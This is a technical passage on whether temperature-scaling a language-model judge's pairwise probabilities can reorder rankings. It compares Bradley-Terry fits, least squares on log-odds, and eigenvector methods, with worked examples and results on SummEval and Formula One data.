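If the probabilities are consistent, one set of scores can make every element zero, and the uniqueness argument shows that the fit has no other solution. Qian and colleagues (2026) state the result with this condition, which they call the "ideal case", and warn that probabilities from language models often violate it.

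### How a penalty can change the order

If the fit also penalises large scores, temperature scaling can change the ranking even when the probabilities are perfectly consistent. Such penalties keep the scores finite when an item never loses or when some groups of items never meet. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, notes that subtracting λ Σ s_i² from the log-likelihood is equivalent to giving the scores a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/(2λ).

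The trouble is that the penalty doesn't shrink all scores by the same fraction, and the fractions depend on the temperature. Suppose the judge compares two items, A and B, only with a reference item that has a score of zero. It compares A with the reference once, with log-odds of 2, and B ten times, with log-odds of 1.5 each time. Without a penalty, A and B score 2/T and 1.5/T, so A is always ahead. With λ = 0.025, the scores are:

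| Item | Comparisons | Log-odds against the reference | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.0 | 1.44 | 0.41 |
| B | 10 | 1.5 | 1.45 | 0.37 |

B is narrowly ahead at T = 1, but A is ahead at T = 4. The order changes at about T = 1.03, so even a slight correction is enough to reverse the ranking here.

For an item with n comparisons against the reference, the best score s satisfies

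n (p̃ − σ(s)) = 2λs

The left side is the pull of the comparisons and the right side is the pull of the penalty. At T = 1, the penalty lowers A's score by 28%, from 2 to 1.44. A's single comparison offsets the penalty only weakly because the logistic curve is fairly flat at high scores, so this drop reduces A's predicted chance of winning only from 0.881 to 0.809. At T = 4, A's score is close to zero, where the curve is steeper. The same comparison offsets more of the penalty there, and A's score falls by only 17%. B has ten comparisons, so its score falls by only 3% at T = 1 and 2% at T = 4.

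Glickman offers another way to see why the penalty breaks the proof. For scores near zero, a penalty of λs² has almost the same effect as giving each item 4λ wins and 4λ losses against an imaginary player with a score of zero. With λ = 0.025, that is a tenth of a win and a tenth of a loss. These imaginary results imply a win probability of 0.5, which is inconsistent with any nonzero score, so the penalty in effect adds inconsistent comparisons to consistent ones. Temperature scaling changes the judge's probabilities but leaves the imaginary ones at 0.5, so their relative influence on the scores changes.

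The example needs unequal numbers of comparisons. If the judge compares every pair equally often, say once, the best scores satisfy

Σ_j σ(s_i − s_j) + 2λs_i = W_i

where W_i is the sum of item i's win probabilities. If we count each item as drawing once with itself, which adds one half to both sides, the left side is the same increasing function of s_i for every item. The scores therefore follow the order of the W_i, whatever the size of the penalty. For consistent probabilities, the W_i follow the order of the judge's underlying scores at every temperature, so the ranking is safe.

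A penalty matters less when each item has more comparisons. Kargi and Salinas fit soft targets with λ = 0.01, and each of their 55 chatbots averages about 900 comparisons. The penalty on a score of 1 pulls with the force of 0.02 wins, which is negligible unless two chatbots are almost exactly tied. When Fathullah and Gales choose comparisons one at a time, they use a much stronger prior, a normal distribution with variance 1 for each score. This corresponds to λ = 0.5, so the penalty on a score of 1 pulls with the force of one win. With their proposed selection rule and averaging over both orders, Flan-T5 3B needed about 20 comparisons per article to reach 90% of its full performance on coherence. That is two or three comparisons for each of the 16 summaries, few enough for the prior to affect the order.

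A developer who wants both a penalty and a stable order can fit the scores once on the original probabilities, then divide them by T. This keeps the order that the penalty produced at T = 1, which in the example puts B ahead of A even though the judge's log-odds favour A.

Freezing some scores can cause the same problem, for example when a developer adds new systems to an existing leaderboard without refitting it. Suppose a new system, D, has log-odds of 2.5 against an opponent with a frozen score of 1, and another, E, has log-odds of 0 against an opponent with a frozen score of 3. Without temperature scaling, D scores 3.5 and E scores 3. With T = 4, D's log-odds fall to 0.625 and its score to 1.625, while E stays at 3 and moves ahead of D. Dividing the frozen scores by 4 as well gives D 0.875 and E 0.75, which restores the original order.

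## When the judge's probabilities do not fit one scale

Penalties and frozen scores can reorder items even when the judge's probabilities are consistent. When the probabilities are inconsistent, as real judges' almost always are at least slightly, a temperature can change the order without penalties or frozen scores.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on AlpacaEval, a collection of varied instructions with answers from many chatbots. They took three chatbots at a time and counted the instructions on which the judge's picks formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. No set of scores can produce a cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, and the rate was highest when the three chatbots were about equally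 good. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin flips would give, since two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles.

Probabilities can also be inconsistent without forming a cycle. Xu and colleagues measured this by predicting each pair's probability from the log-odds of the other two pairs, then computing how far the judge's probability was from the prediction. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, two sets of chatbots had the same cycle rate, 3.98%, but different average deviations, 0.1121 and 0.1215.

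The win rates of 20 chatbots, computed by averaging GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities over all instructions, contained no cycles but still didn't fit one scale. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the chatbots, had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. On one scale, GPT-4-Turbo would also have 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, but it had 0.72.

Averaging can cause this on its own. Suppose that on one instruction the judge's log-odds are 2 for A over B, −0.2 for B over C and 1.8 for A over C, and on another they are −2, 2.3 and 0.3. Each set is consistent, but the average probabilities are 0.50, 0.68 and 0.72, the same as the three win rates above. A leaderboard that averages over many instructions can therefore be inconsistent even if the judge is consistent on each one.

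Position bias explains some of the cycles on individual instructions. Xu and colleagues found more cycles on instructions where swapping the two answers changed GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities more. Judging each pair in both orders, instead of one random order, reduced its inconsistency by 17% to 44%. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on instructions where swapping never changed its pick, so position bias isn't the only cause. Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

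### The soft fit ranks by total win probability

A Bradley-Terry fit returns scores whether or not the probabilities are consistent. As *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out, it is not clear that these scores recover the right probabilities when the model's assumption fails. But if the judge compares every pair equally often, we know exactly what order the scores will have: the soft fit ranks the items by W_i, the sum of item i's win probabilities against all other items. The earlier argument about penalties also proves this, because it doesn't require consistent probabilities and works without a penalty. If we count each item as drawing once with itself, the best scores satisfy

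Σ_j σ(s_i − s_j) = W_i + 1/2

The left side is the same increasing function of s_i for every item, so an item with a higher W_i must have a higher score, and items with equal W_i must have equal scores. Comparing each pair m times multiplies both sides of the condition by m, so the order stays the same.

The log-likelihood shows why only the sums matter. The contribution of one comparison simplifies to

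p_ij s_i + (1 − p_ij) s_j − ln(e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

The last term doesn't involve the judge's probabilities. Summed over all pairs, the other terms give Σ_i W_i s_i, so the probabilities affect the fit only through the sums W_i. In the inconsistent version of the running example, the judge's probabilities differ from the fitted model's on every pair but have the same sums, so the soft fit gives both the same scores.

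This result is much older than language models. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe as "familiar" the fact that the model ranks teams in the order of their won-lost records when every team plays every other equally often. *Ranking Participants in Tournaments by means of Rating Functions* credits a more general version to Stob in 1985. Hamilton and colleagues describe a related 1963 result by Bühlmann and Huber, which derives the Bradley-Terry model from the assumption that win totals contain all the information about the items' strengths.

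In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the version for probabilities, with and without consistency. They were studying models trained on feedback from people who disagree. They call the average win probability the Borda count, after a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks lower. Their proof assumes that all pairs are equally likely to be compared and includes a penalty on large scores.

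Published results agree with the theorem. Fathullah and Gales ranked the SummEval summaries from all 240 comparisons per article, with both the soft fit and a simpler model that fits score differences to the probabilities by least squares. When every pair is compared in both orders, the least-squares model also ranks by total win probability. With Flan-T5 3B as judge, the two models had rank correlations of 0.492 and 0.491 for coherence, and both averaged 0.423 over the four qualities.

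### A reversal without a cycle

Temperature scaling changes every probability, so it also changes the sums. For consistent probabilities the order of the sums stays the same, but for inconsistent ones it may not. Suppose a judge compares three items once each, with these results:

| Pair | Log-odds | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −0.2 | 0.450 | 0.475 |
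| A over C | 6.0 | 0.998 | 0.953 |
| B over C | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.777 |

The sums and the soft-fit scores, with C fixed at zero, are:

| Item | Sum at T = 1 | Score at T = 1 | Sum at T = 2 | Score at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.448 | 3.18 | 1.428 | 1.96 |
| B | 1.474 | 3.22 | 1.302 | 1.76 |
| C | 0.078 | 0 | 0.270 | 0 |

B leads at T = 1 and A leads at T = 2. The leader changes at about T = 1.11, a mild correction that would lower a probability of 0.90 only to 0.88.

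B gains on A by beating it and loses ground by doing worse against C than A does. At T = 1, the gain is 0.100 and the loss is 0.073, so B is ahead by 0.026 before rounding. The loss is small because the judge gives both A and B probabilities near 1 of beating C. The logistic curve is so flat there that a 3.5 difference in their log-odds changes the probabilities little. At T = 2, the log-odds of A and B against C fall to 3 and 1.25, where the curve is steeper, so the loss grows to 0.175. B's gain from beating A halves to 0.050.

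The judge's picks contain no cycle, since B beats both A and C, and A beats C, but the sizes of its log-odds are inconsistent. The log-odds for A over B and B over C add up to 2.3, which implies a 0.909 chance that A beats C, but the judge's probability is 0.998. A developer who counted cycles would find none and might wrongly conclude that temperature scaling couldn't change the ranking. Comparing cycle counts before and after scaling wouldn't help either, because a positive temperature never changes a pick and so can't create or remove a cycle.

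However, inconsistency doesn't always put the order at risk. The difference between two sums is

W_i − W_k = (p_ik − p_ki) + Σ_j (p_ij − p_kj)

where j runs over the other items. Temperature scaling can change the size of each bracket but not its sign, because a larger probability stays larger. If i beats k and does at least as well as k against everyone else, every bracket is positive or zero, and i stays ahead at every temperature. A swap therefore requires each item to do better than the other in at least one of these comparisons.

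The win rates that Xu and colleagues report for three chatbots pass this test. GPT-4-Turbo ties with GPT-4o and does better than GPT-4o against Claude 3 Opus, so no temperature applied to the three rates could put GPT-4o ahead, even though the rates are inconsistent. When the probabilities are consistent, every pair of items passes, because the item with the higher score does better against every opponent.

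### From counting wins to adding log-odds

At very low temperatures, every probability above 0.5 is close to 1 and every probability below 0.5 is close to 0. An item's sum is then close to its number of wins, so the soft fit ranks by wins, like the hard fit. In the example, B has two wins, A has one and C has none. If two items have the same number of wins, the soft fit separates them by their closest comparisons, because a narrow loss still adds a little to an item's sum and a narrow win adds a little less than 1.

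At very high temperatures, all log-odds are close to zero, where σ(x) is approximately 1/2 + x/4. With n items, the sums become

W_i ≈ (n − 1)/2 + (1/(4T)) Σ_{j≠i} log-odds(i,j)

Only the last sum differs between items, so the fit ranks them by total log-odds. The totals are 5.8 for A, 2.7 for B and −8.5 for C, so A ranks first.

The temperature determines how much the margin of a win counts. At temperatures near zero, a win at 0.51 counts as much as a win at 0.99. At T = 1, A's win over C exceeds one half by 0.498 and B's by 0.424, so A's win counts 1.17 times as much. At very high temperatures it counts 2.4 times as much, the ratio of their logits (6.0 and 2.5), so a few extreme probabilities can decide the ranking. This matters for overconfident judges, which give many extreme probabilities and also need temperatures above 1.

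### Hard and soft fits on SummEval

Real judges offer a way to test whether confidence affects rankings, because the hard fit discards confidence and the soft fit keeps it. Qian and colleagues compared the two fits for eight open language models on SummEval. Each model compared all the summaries of each article in both orders, on all four qualities. The prompt asked which summary was better on one quality and told the model to answer directly with A or B. The researchers averaged the two orders and fitted both kinds of scores. The average rank correlations with the human scores, times 100, were:

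| Judge | Coherence, hard | Coherence, soft | Four qualities, hard | Four qualities, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.88 | 48.40 | 45.03 | 45.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.31 | 13.36 | 16.00 | 15.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.49 | 34.42 | 34.15 | 34.06 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47.01 | 42.04 | 45.48 | 43.56 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.89 | 46.51 | 45.22 | 44.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.42 | 44.79 | 44.61 | 42.40 |
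| DeepSeek-7B | 32.91 | 30.65 | 36.11 | 33.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.57 | 61.20 | 49.98 | 50.40 |

The hard fit did better in 19 of the 32 combinations of judge and quality, and the soft fit in the other 13. Many differences were small, but for Qwen2.5-7B on coherence the hard fit was ahead by 6.6 points, and for Phi-3.5-mini by 5.0 points.

The hard and soft fits use the same picks, and rank correlation depends only on order, so their average correlations can differ only if the fits rank the summaries differently for at least one article. The averages differ for Qwen2.5-7B, so its confidence levels changed the rankings. If its probabilities had been consistent, both fits would have given the same order. The hard fit is the limit of the soft fit as T approaches zero, so this difference suggests that lowering the temperature far enough would change the order for this judge.

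Rankings can change even when the average result barely does, because some articles' rankings can move closer to the human order while others move away. Gemma-2-9B's two coherence results differ by only 0.37 points, but this doesn't show that its rankings stayed the same.

The gaps were often larger on Topical-Chat, a set of 60 dialogues with six candidate replies each. Averaged over four qualities, Mistral-7B scored 48.35 with the hard fit and 40.39 with the soft fit, and Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.22 and 35.77. Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with the soft fit, at 53.26 against 50.67. Using confidence therefore improved some judges' rankings and worsened others.

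### Ties and infinite scores

Some of the difference between the fits could come from ties. When two summaries win equally often, the hard fit gives them the same score, but the soft fit usually separates them. This changes the correlation even though no pair has swapped places. The soft fit might rank the two summaries in the same order at every positive temperature.

Ties between pairs of summaries are unlikely to explain the 6.6 points, though. If people rank two summaries five places apart and the hard fit ties them, putting them in the wrong order lowers Spearman's correlation for 16 items by about 0.8 points. A gap of 6.6 points would need about eight such mistakes per article, and 16 summaries form only eight separate pairs. Ties among larger groups could have a bigger effect. Such ties are a sign of inconsistency, because without cycles or probabilities of exactly 0.5, the 16 summaries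 have 16 different win counts, from 15 down to 0.

A hard fit also has no finite solution if one summary, or a group of them, beats all the others. Butler and Whelan note that iterative fitting then converges slowly, if at all, and that this is usually why a fit reaches its iteration limit. The right order is still the order of wins, since every member of such a group has more wins than any summary outside it. But a program that stops early could leave two close scores in the wrong order. Ranking directly by win counts would avoid this error.

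### Cycle rates and the average-probability baseline

Qian and colleagues attribute the hard fit's advantage to cycles. They find that judges with more cycles generally gain more from the hard fit. Mistral-7B is an exception, with many cycles on coherence but a soft fit that does as well or better on some qualities. The two fits can also disagree without any cycle, as in the three-item example, which may be one reason the pattern isn't stricter.

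Their cycle rate also appears to include position bias. They show the rates for SummEval in charts, but for engagingness on Topical-Chat they give an average of 0.44 over the eight judges. With six replies, the rate can't exceed 0.40 if the judge has one pick per pair. Every set of three replies without a cycle includes exactly one that beats the other two, so we can count these sets from the number of wins each reply has. The count is lowest when the 15 wins are split as evenly as possible, as 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, which gives 12 sets without a cycle. At most 8 of the 20 sets can therefore be cycles.

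The rate can be higher if the count uses the probabilities before they are averaged over the two orders, as the paper's formula does. The judge can then prefer i to k in one order and k to i in the other. A judge that always picks the first answer would have a cycle in both directions for every three answers, so its rate would be 2. After averaging, its probabilities would all be one half or close to it. The published rates therefore don't measure how inconsistent the fitted probabilities were.

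The same ambiguity affects the Avg-Prob baseline, which ranks summaries by their average win probability. By the theorem, Avg-Prob must give the same order as the soft fit, and therefore the same correlation, when both use the same inputs and all pairs are compared. But the two correlations differ in all 32 combinations, and Avg-Prob's is lower in 30 of them. For Llama-3.1-8B on consistency, its correlation is 31.89, compared with 45.12 for the soft fit.

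Different inputs are the most likely explanation. Qian and colleagues say they averaged the two orders for all methods based on Bradley-Terry, but they define Avg-Prob with the original p_ij. If Avg-Prob was computed that way, it scored each summary using only the comparisons in which that summary came first, half of those it took part in. A position bias that added the same amount to all log-odds would not have changed the ranking by these averages if the probabilities were consistent, so the bias probably varied between pairs, or the single-order probabilities were noisier.

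The soft fit probably beats Avg-Prob because its inputs are averaged over the two presentation orders. The researchers attribute both fits' better results to forcing all comparisons onto one scale, but this can't be right for the soft fit, which gives exactly the same ranking as the averaged probabilities when all pairs are compared. Order averaging doesn't confound the comparison between the hard and soft fits, since both use it.

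### The claim that temperature has no impact

The three-item example shows that a temperature can change the ranking, so Fathullah and Gales's claim that it has "no impact at all" is not true in general. The SummEval results make the claim doubtful in practice too, since Qwen2.5-7B is one of the judges Fathullah and Gales used.

How much the order depends on temperature may vary with the prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B on coherence, Qian and colleagues found a correlation of 44.79 with the soft fit and 51.42 with the hard fit. Another study used a different prompt and found 50.4 with the soft fit, close to Qian and colleagues' result for the hard fit. The large gap between their two fits might therefore be partly specific to their prompt.

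In the SummEval comparison, going from the soft fit to the hard fit lowers the temperature from 1 towards zero, whereas the usual correction, for an overconfident judge, raises it above 1. We therefore can't tell from the gap how many summaries would swap places at T = 2, or whether the new order would agree better with people. A developer who has saved the judge's probabilities for all pairs can count the swaps without calling the judge again, by computing the sums at T = 1 and at the fitted temperature and comparing the two orders.

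## Which ranking methods always keep the order

The soft fit adds up win probabilities, and a temperature changes some of them more than others, so the temperature can reorder the items. A ranking method keeps the order if it uses only which item won each comparison, because a temperature never changes the winner. It also keeps the order if dividing every log-odds by T divides every score by T. *Ranking stability under uniform preference intensification in pairwise comparison matrices* (Calvo and Mazurek, 2026) calls this property degree-one homogeneity.

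### Methods that use only the winners

Win counts and the hard fit use only the judge's picks, which temperature scaling does not change. The hard fit therefore gives the same scores after scaling, even if it penalizes large scores or holds some scores fixed.

A Kemeny ranking, which is the order that contradicts as few of the judge's picks as possible, also stays the same. Some versions weight each contradicted pick by its log-odds. Temperature scaling then divides the total for every possible order by T, so the same order still has the lowest total. However, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) note in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general.

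Methods that use only the judge's picks also keep the same ranking under other corrections. A developer can move every probability a fifth of the way towards one half, or cube the log-odds, without changing the win counts. Tran (2011), in *Pairwise ranking*, observes that only methods of this kind can keep the ranking unchanged under every increasing transformation of the comparisons. However, they ignore how sure the judge was of each pick.

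### Least squares on the log-odds

Let ℓ_ij be the judge's log-odds for i over j, and let w_ij be the number of times it compared them. If it compared a pair more than once, ℓ_ij is the average. Least squares chooses the scores that minimise

Σ w_ij (ℓ_ij − (s_i − s_j))²

where the sum runs over the pairs that the judge compared. After temperature scaling, the fit must find scores u that minimise

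Σ w_ij (ℓ_ij/T − (u_i − u_j))²

Writing v_i = T·u_i turns this into

(1/T²) Σ w_ij (ℓ_ij − (v_i − v_j))²

This is the original sum multiplied by a constant, so the best v are the original scores s, and u = s/T. The proof holds even if the probabilities are inconsistent or some comparisons are missing.

The comparisons do have to connect all the items, or the scores are not unique. At the minimum, the slope with respect to each score is zero, which gives

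Σ_j w_ij (s_i − s_j) = Σ_j w_ij ℓ_ij

Suppose two sets of scores satisfy this, and let d_i be the difference between them for item i. Then Σ_j w_ij (d_i − d_j) = 0 for every item. For the item with the largest d, no term in this sum can be negative, so every term is zero and all its opponents have the same d. The same argument applies to those opponents, then to theirs, until it reaches every item. The two sets of scores therefore differ only by a constant.

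Adding a penalty of λ Σ s_i² to a least-squares fit of the log-odds doesn't change the order, because substituting s_i = u_i/T takes a factor of 1/T² out of both the squared error and the penalty. The same penalty can change the order in a Bradley-Terry fit. If the developer holds some scores fixed, the order can still change unless those scores are also divided by T.

If the judge compares every pair once and the scores sum to zero, the equation for the slope reduces to

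s_i = (1/n) Σ_j ℓ_ij

Each item's score is its total log-odds divided by the number of items. For the judge whose soft fit put B first at T = 1 and A first at T = 2, this gives:

| Item | Wins | Total log-odds | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5.8 | 1.93 | 0.97 |
| B | 2 | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | −8.5 | −2.83 | −1.42 |

At every temperature, least squares ranks A first and win counts rank B first. Each method keeps its order, but the two orders differ, so keeping the order is not evidence that a method's ranking is correct.

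Unlike win counts, least squares is guaranteed to keep the order only under temperature scaling. Suppose two items are tied with each other. The first has log-odds of 2.5 and 0.2 against two other items, and the second has 1.3 against both. The first ranks higher because its log-odds total 2.7, compared with 2.6 for the second. If the developer moves every probability a fifth of the way towards one half instead of applying a temperature, the totals become 1.81 and 1.98, and the second item ranks higher.

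### Splitting the log-odds into a ranking and a cyclic part

The fitted scores account for only part of an inconsistent judge's log-odds. Jiang and colleagues study what remains, using a branch of mathematics called combinatorial Hodge theory. They write each log-odds as

ℓ_ij = (s_i − s_j) + r_ij

where the remainders r_ij for each item, weighted by w_ij, add up to zero. In the three-item example:

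| Pair | Log-odds | Score difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −0.2 | 1.03 | −1.23 |
| B over C | 2.5 | 3.73 | −1.23 |
| A over C | 6.0 | 4.77 | 1.23 |

The remainders form a cycle, with A over C, C over B and B over A, each by 1.23. No scores can reproduce any part of this cycle, because each item wins one comparison and loses the other by the same amount. When some pairs are missing, the remainders can also contain longer cycles that don't show up in any set of three items.

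The score differences and the cycle are orthogonal parts of the log-odds, so their sums of squares, 37.73 and 4.56, add up to the total of 42.29. Jiang and colleagues call the cycle's share of this total the cyclicity ratio, which here is 4.56/42.29 = 0.108. A temperature T divides both parts by T and their squares by T², so the ratio stays at 0.108. By this measure, temperature scaling can't make a judge's probabilities more consistent, even when it improves their calibration.

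Log-odds can have a cyclic part even if the picks form no cycle, as in the three-item example. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) adds that the picks become cyclic when the cyclic part dominates. A judge that ranks seven items without a cycle but gives every winner the same probability has a cyclicity ratio of 0.24, because any scores that place the second item above the last must give the first item a larger margin over the last than over the second.

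The split also shows which places in a ranking are doubtful. Jiang and colleagues ranked six films from Netflix ratings. For each pair of films and each third film, they divided the average cyclic effect by the pair's score difference. The result exceeded 1 in only two cases, at 3.6 and 4.1. Both involved the order of *Witness* and *October Sky*, and they concluded that this order should not be trusted. In the three-item example, the same calculation gives 1.19 for A and B, the pair that the soft fit reverses, but only 0.26 for A and C and 0.33 for B and C. T cancels from these figures, so a developer can compute them before choosing a temperature.

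### The same problem in decision analysis

Researchers in decision analysis studied this question before anyone used language models as judges. They arrange an expert's ratios in a pairwise comparison matrix, where a_ij is the ratio for option i over option j. A judge's odds also form such a matrix, and temperature scaling raises every entry to the power 1/T.

Petróczy and Csató (2020), in *Revenue allocation in Formula One*, call a method scale invariant if raising every entry to the same positive power never changes the ranking. They prove that the row geometric mean has this property. This method gives item i the weight

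w_i ∝ (a_i1 · a_i2 · … · a_in)^(1/n)

The row geometric mean ranks one item above another exactly when the product of the odds in its row is larger. Temperature scaling raises both products to the same positive power, so it can't change which is larger. The logarithm of an item's weight is the average log-odds in its row, so this method is equivalent to least squares on the log-odds.

Csató (2018) proves in *A characterization of the Logarithmic Least Squares Method* that logarithmic least squares is the only method that ignores any change multiplying the ratios around a cycle of three items by the same factor and returns the right weights when the ratios are consistent. In log-odds, such a change adds the same amount to i over j, j over k and k over i, so every row total stays the same. Other methods can still be scale invariant, as win counts are.

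### Why the eigenvector method can reorder items

The usual choice in decision analysis is a different method, the eigenvector method, which Thomas Saaty proposed in the 1970s. It finds positive weights that satisfy

λ w_i = Σ_j a_ij w_j

where λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. An item's weight is proportional to the sum of its odds against the others, each multiplied by the opponent's weight, so beating a strong item counts for more. Since the method adds odds instead of log-odds, raising them to a power changes the terms unequally.

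Bozóki and Csató (2026), in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, give two tournaments as examples, both from Genest, Lapointe and Drury (1993), *On a proposal of Jensen for the analysis of ordinal pairwise preferences*. In the first, six players each meet once, and every winner has odds of p to 1:

| Player | Beats | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
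| 2 | 4, 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 4, 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 2, 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The row geometric mean ranks the players by wins for every value of p. The eigenvector method ranks Player 4 last when p is small but above Players 2, 5 and 6 when p is large. Bozóki and Csató place this change at around p = 3.5, and solving the equations gives p = 3.40, which corresponds to a win probability of 0.77.

Subtracting the equation for Player 2 from the one for Player 4 shows that Player 4 ranks ahead of Player 2 exactly when Player 1's weight is more than twice Player 2's. As p grows, Player 1's weight increases relative to those of the middle players, and a single win over Player 1 becomes worth more than the two wins each of them has. If a judge gave every winner a probability of 0.80, p would be 4 and Player 4 would rank third. Any temperature above about 1.13 would put Player 4 last.

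The second tournament has seven items. The row geometric mean puts them in the order 1 to 7 at every p, with 2 and 3 tied and 5 and 6 tied. At p = 2, the eigenvector method gives the same order, apart from the ties. At p = 4, it gives 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 7, 6, which swaps three neighbouring pairs, including the top two. Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes p from 4 to 2.

This example also shows that scaling down all the log-odds by the same factor can make a judge look more consistent under the consistency ratio, a common measure in decision analysis based on the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Practitioners usually accept a matrix if the ratio is below 0.10. In the seven-item tournament, the ratio falls from about 0.65 at p = 4 to about 0.13 at p = 2, although the judge's picks and the relative sizes of its log-odds haven't changed. The cyclicity ratio is 0.67 in both cases.

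With three items, the eigenvector method and the row geometric mean give the same weights, so no reversal is possible. *Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom* (Csató, 2017) left open whether a reversal could occur with four or five items. Calvo and Mazurek show that one can occur with four, using a matrix in which two items swap places when winning odds of 2 become 4. They also find a reversal in a NASA study of equipment for a planned space station near the Moon. Two of the first six items swap when the value of a win rises from 2 to 6, even though the original matrix passes the usual consistency test with a ratio of 0.08. In their simulations, reversals became more frequent as the number of items grew.

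### Reversals in Formula One results

Petróczy and Csató looked for reversals in the 2014 Formula One season. They gave a team one goal each time one of its cars finished ahead of a rival team's car, and used the ratio of goals as the odds. Mercedes beat Red Bull by 61 goals to 14, which gives odds of 4.36. They then raised all the odds to a power α, which corresponds to 1/T, to control how unequally the teams would share the prize money.

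The row geometric mean ranked the 11 teams in the official order at every α. With the eigenvector method, McLaren overtook Ferrari once α passed 0.11 and overtook Williams once α passed 1.5. Sauber also overtook Marussia at some α. For very small α, the eigenvector method ranked Ferrari above McLaren and Marussia above Sauber, as the row geometric mean did. We should expect this at high temperatures, where a_ij^(1/T) is approximately 1 + ℓ_ij/T and the eigenvector weights depend on the average log-odds.

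The powers of 0.11 and 1.5 correspond to temperatures of about 9 and 0.67, and between those temperatures the order stays Williams, McLaren, Ferrari. Reversals therefore occur in real data, but a typical correction for overconfidence, with T between 1 and 3, would not have changed the order of these three teams.

### Comparing the methods

Two further methods belong in the comparison. Tran describes the tropical eigenvector, which replaces the sum in the eigenvector equation with its largest term. In log-odds, its scores m satisfy

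λ + m_i = max_j (ℓ_ij + m_j)

Dividing every term in the equation for the tropical scores m by T gives the same equation for m/T, so temperature scaling doesn't change their order. The eigenvector ranking approaches the tropical ranking as the temperature approaches zero, provided the tropical scores are unique and have no ties.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) mentions Rank Centrality among the methods that can handle large sets of comparisons. Rank Centrality scores each item by the share of time a random walk spends there, where the walk moves from i to j more often the more likely j is to beat i. Temperature scaling can change the resulting order. In the three-item example, B leads A by 0.52 to 0.46 at T = 1, but A leads B by 0.49 to 0.44 at T = 2.

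The table assumes inconsistent probabilities, one positive temperature and a fixed set of comparisons:

| Method | What it uses | Can a temperature reverse two items? |
|---|---|---|
| Win counts | Picks | No |
| Hard fit | Picks | No |
| Kemeny ranking | Picks, sometimes weighted by log-odds | No |
| Least squares on log-odds, or row geometric mean | Log-odds | No, it divides the scores by T |
| Tropical eigenvector | Log-odds | No, it divides the scores by T |
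| Average win probability | Probabilities | Yes, with three or more items |
| Soft fit | Probabilities | Yes, with three or more items |
| Rank Centrality | Probabilities | Yes, with three or more items |
| Sum of odds | Odds | Yes, with three or more items |
| Eigenvector method | Odds | Yes, with four or more items |

Two methods that never reverse items can disagree completely. Tran proves that for any two orders of the same four or more items, there is a comparison matrix for which least squares gives one order and the tropical eigenvector gives the other.

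### The cost of using log-odds

Least squares on the log-odds keeps the order and uses the judge's confidence, but a few probabilities near 0 or 1 can decide the ranking, as they can in the soft fit at very high temperatures. In the three-item example, A leads only because the judge gives it a 0.998 chance of beating C. If that probability were below 0.948, B would lead. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, though the increase may reflect little about the answers.

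In the Formula One data, a single goal could change the ranking by total log-odds. Ferrari's total is 8.87 and McLaren's is 8.76. McLaren beat Sauber by 70 goals to 2. If Sauber had scored one goal instead of two, McLaren's total would have risen by 0.69, putting it ahead of Ferrari. With average win probabilities, the same change would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the two teams. Jiang and colleagues also tried log-odds on their Netflix data but left out the results because they were poor. They had expected this because nothing suggested that a logarithmic scale suited film ratings.

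A probability of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so least squares can't use it. A developer who has the judge's logits can compute the log-odds directly from them, which avoids rounding to 0 or 1. With sampled votes, adding imaginary votes to both sides keeps the log-odds finite. Petróczy and Csató suggest the same kind of fix for teams that never beat a rival.

Any such adjustment has to come before temperature scaling. Suppose a developer caps probabilities at 0.99, which limits log-odds to 4.6. Item A has log-odds of 6 and 0 against two other items, item B has 2.6 against both, and A and B are tied with each other. If the cap is applied before scaling, the totals are 4.6 for A and 5.2 for B, and B leads at every temperature. If the cap is applied after scaling, B leads at T = 1, but at T = 2 no log-odds reach the cap and A leads 3.0 to 2.6.

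Another way to limit the effect of extreme values is to give them less weight in the fit. A natural weight is p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and close to zero near 0 and 1. But if the developer recomputes the weights after temperature scaling, the ranking can change. In the three-item example, B then leads A by 0.16 at T = 1 but trails by 0.13 at T = 2. Computing the weights once, from the original probabilities, keeps B ahead at every temperature.

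## Pooling several judges, prompts or criteria

So far, we have considered one judge that gives one probability per pair, with the same temperature for every pair. But developers often combine several judges, give one judge several prompts, or rank on several criteria. Temperature scaling can then change the winner of a single comparison, which it can never do with one judge and one prompt.

### Scaling before averaging

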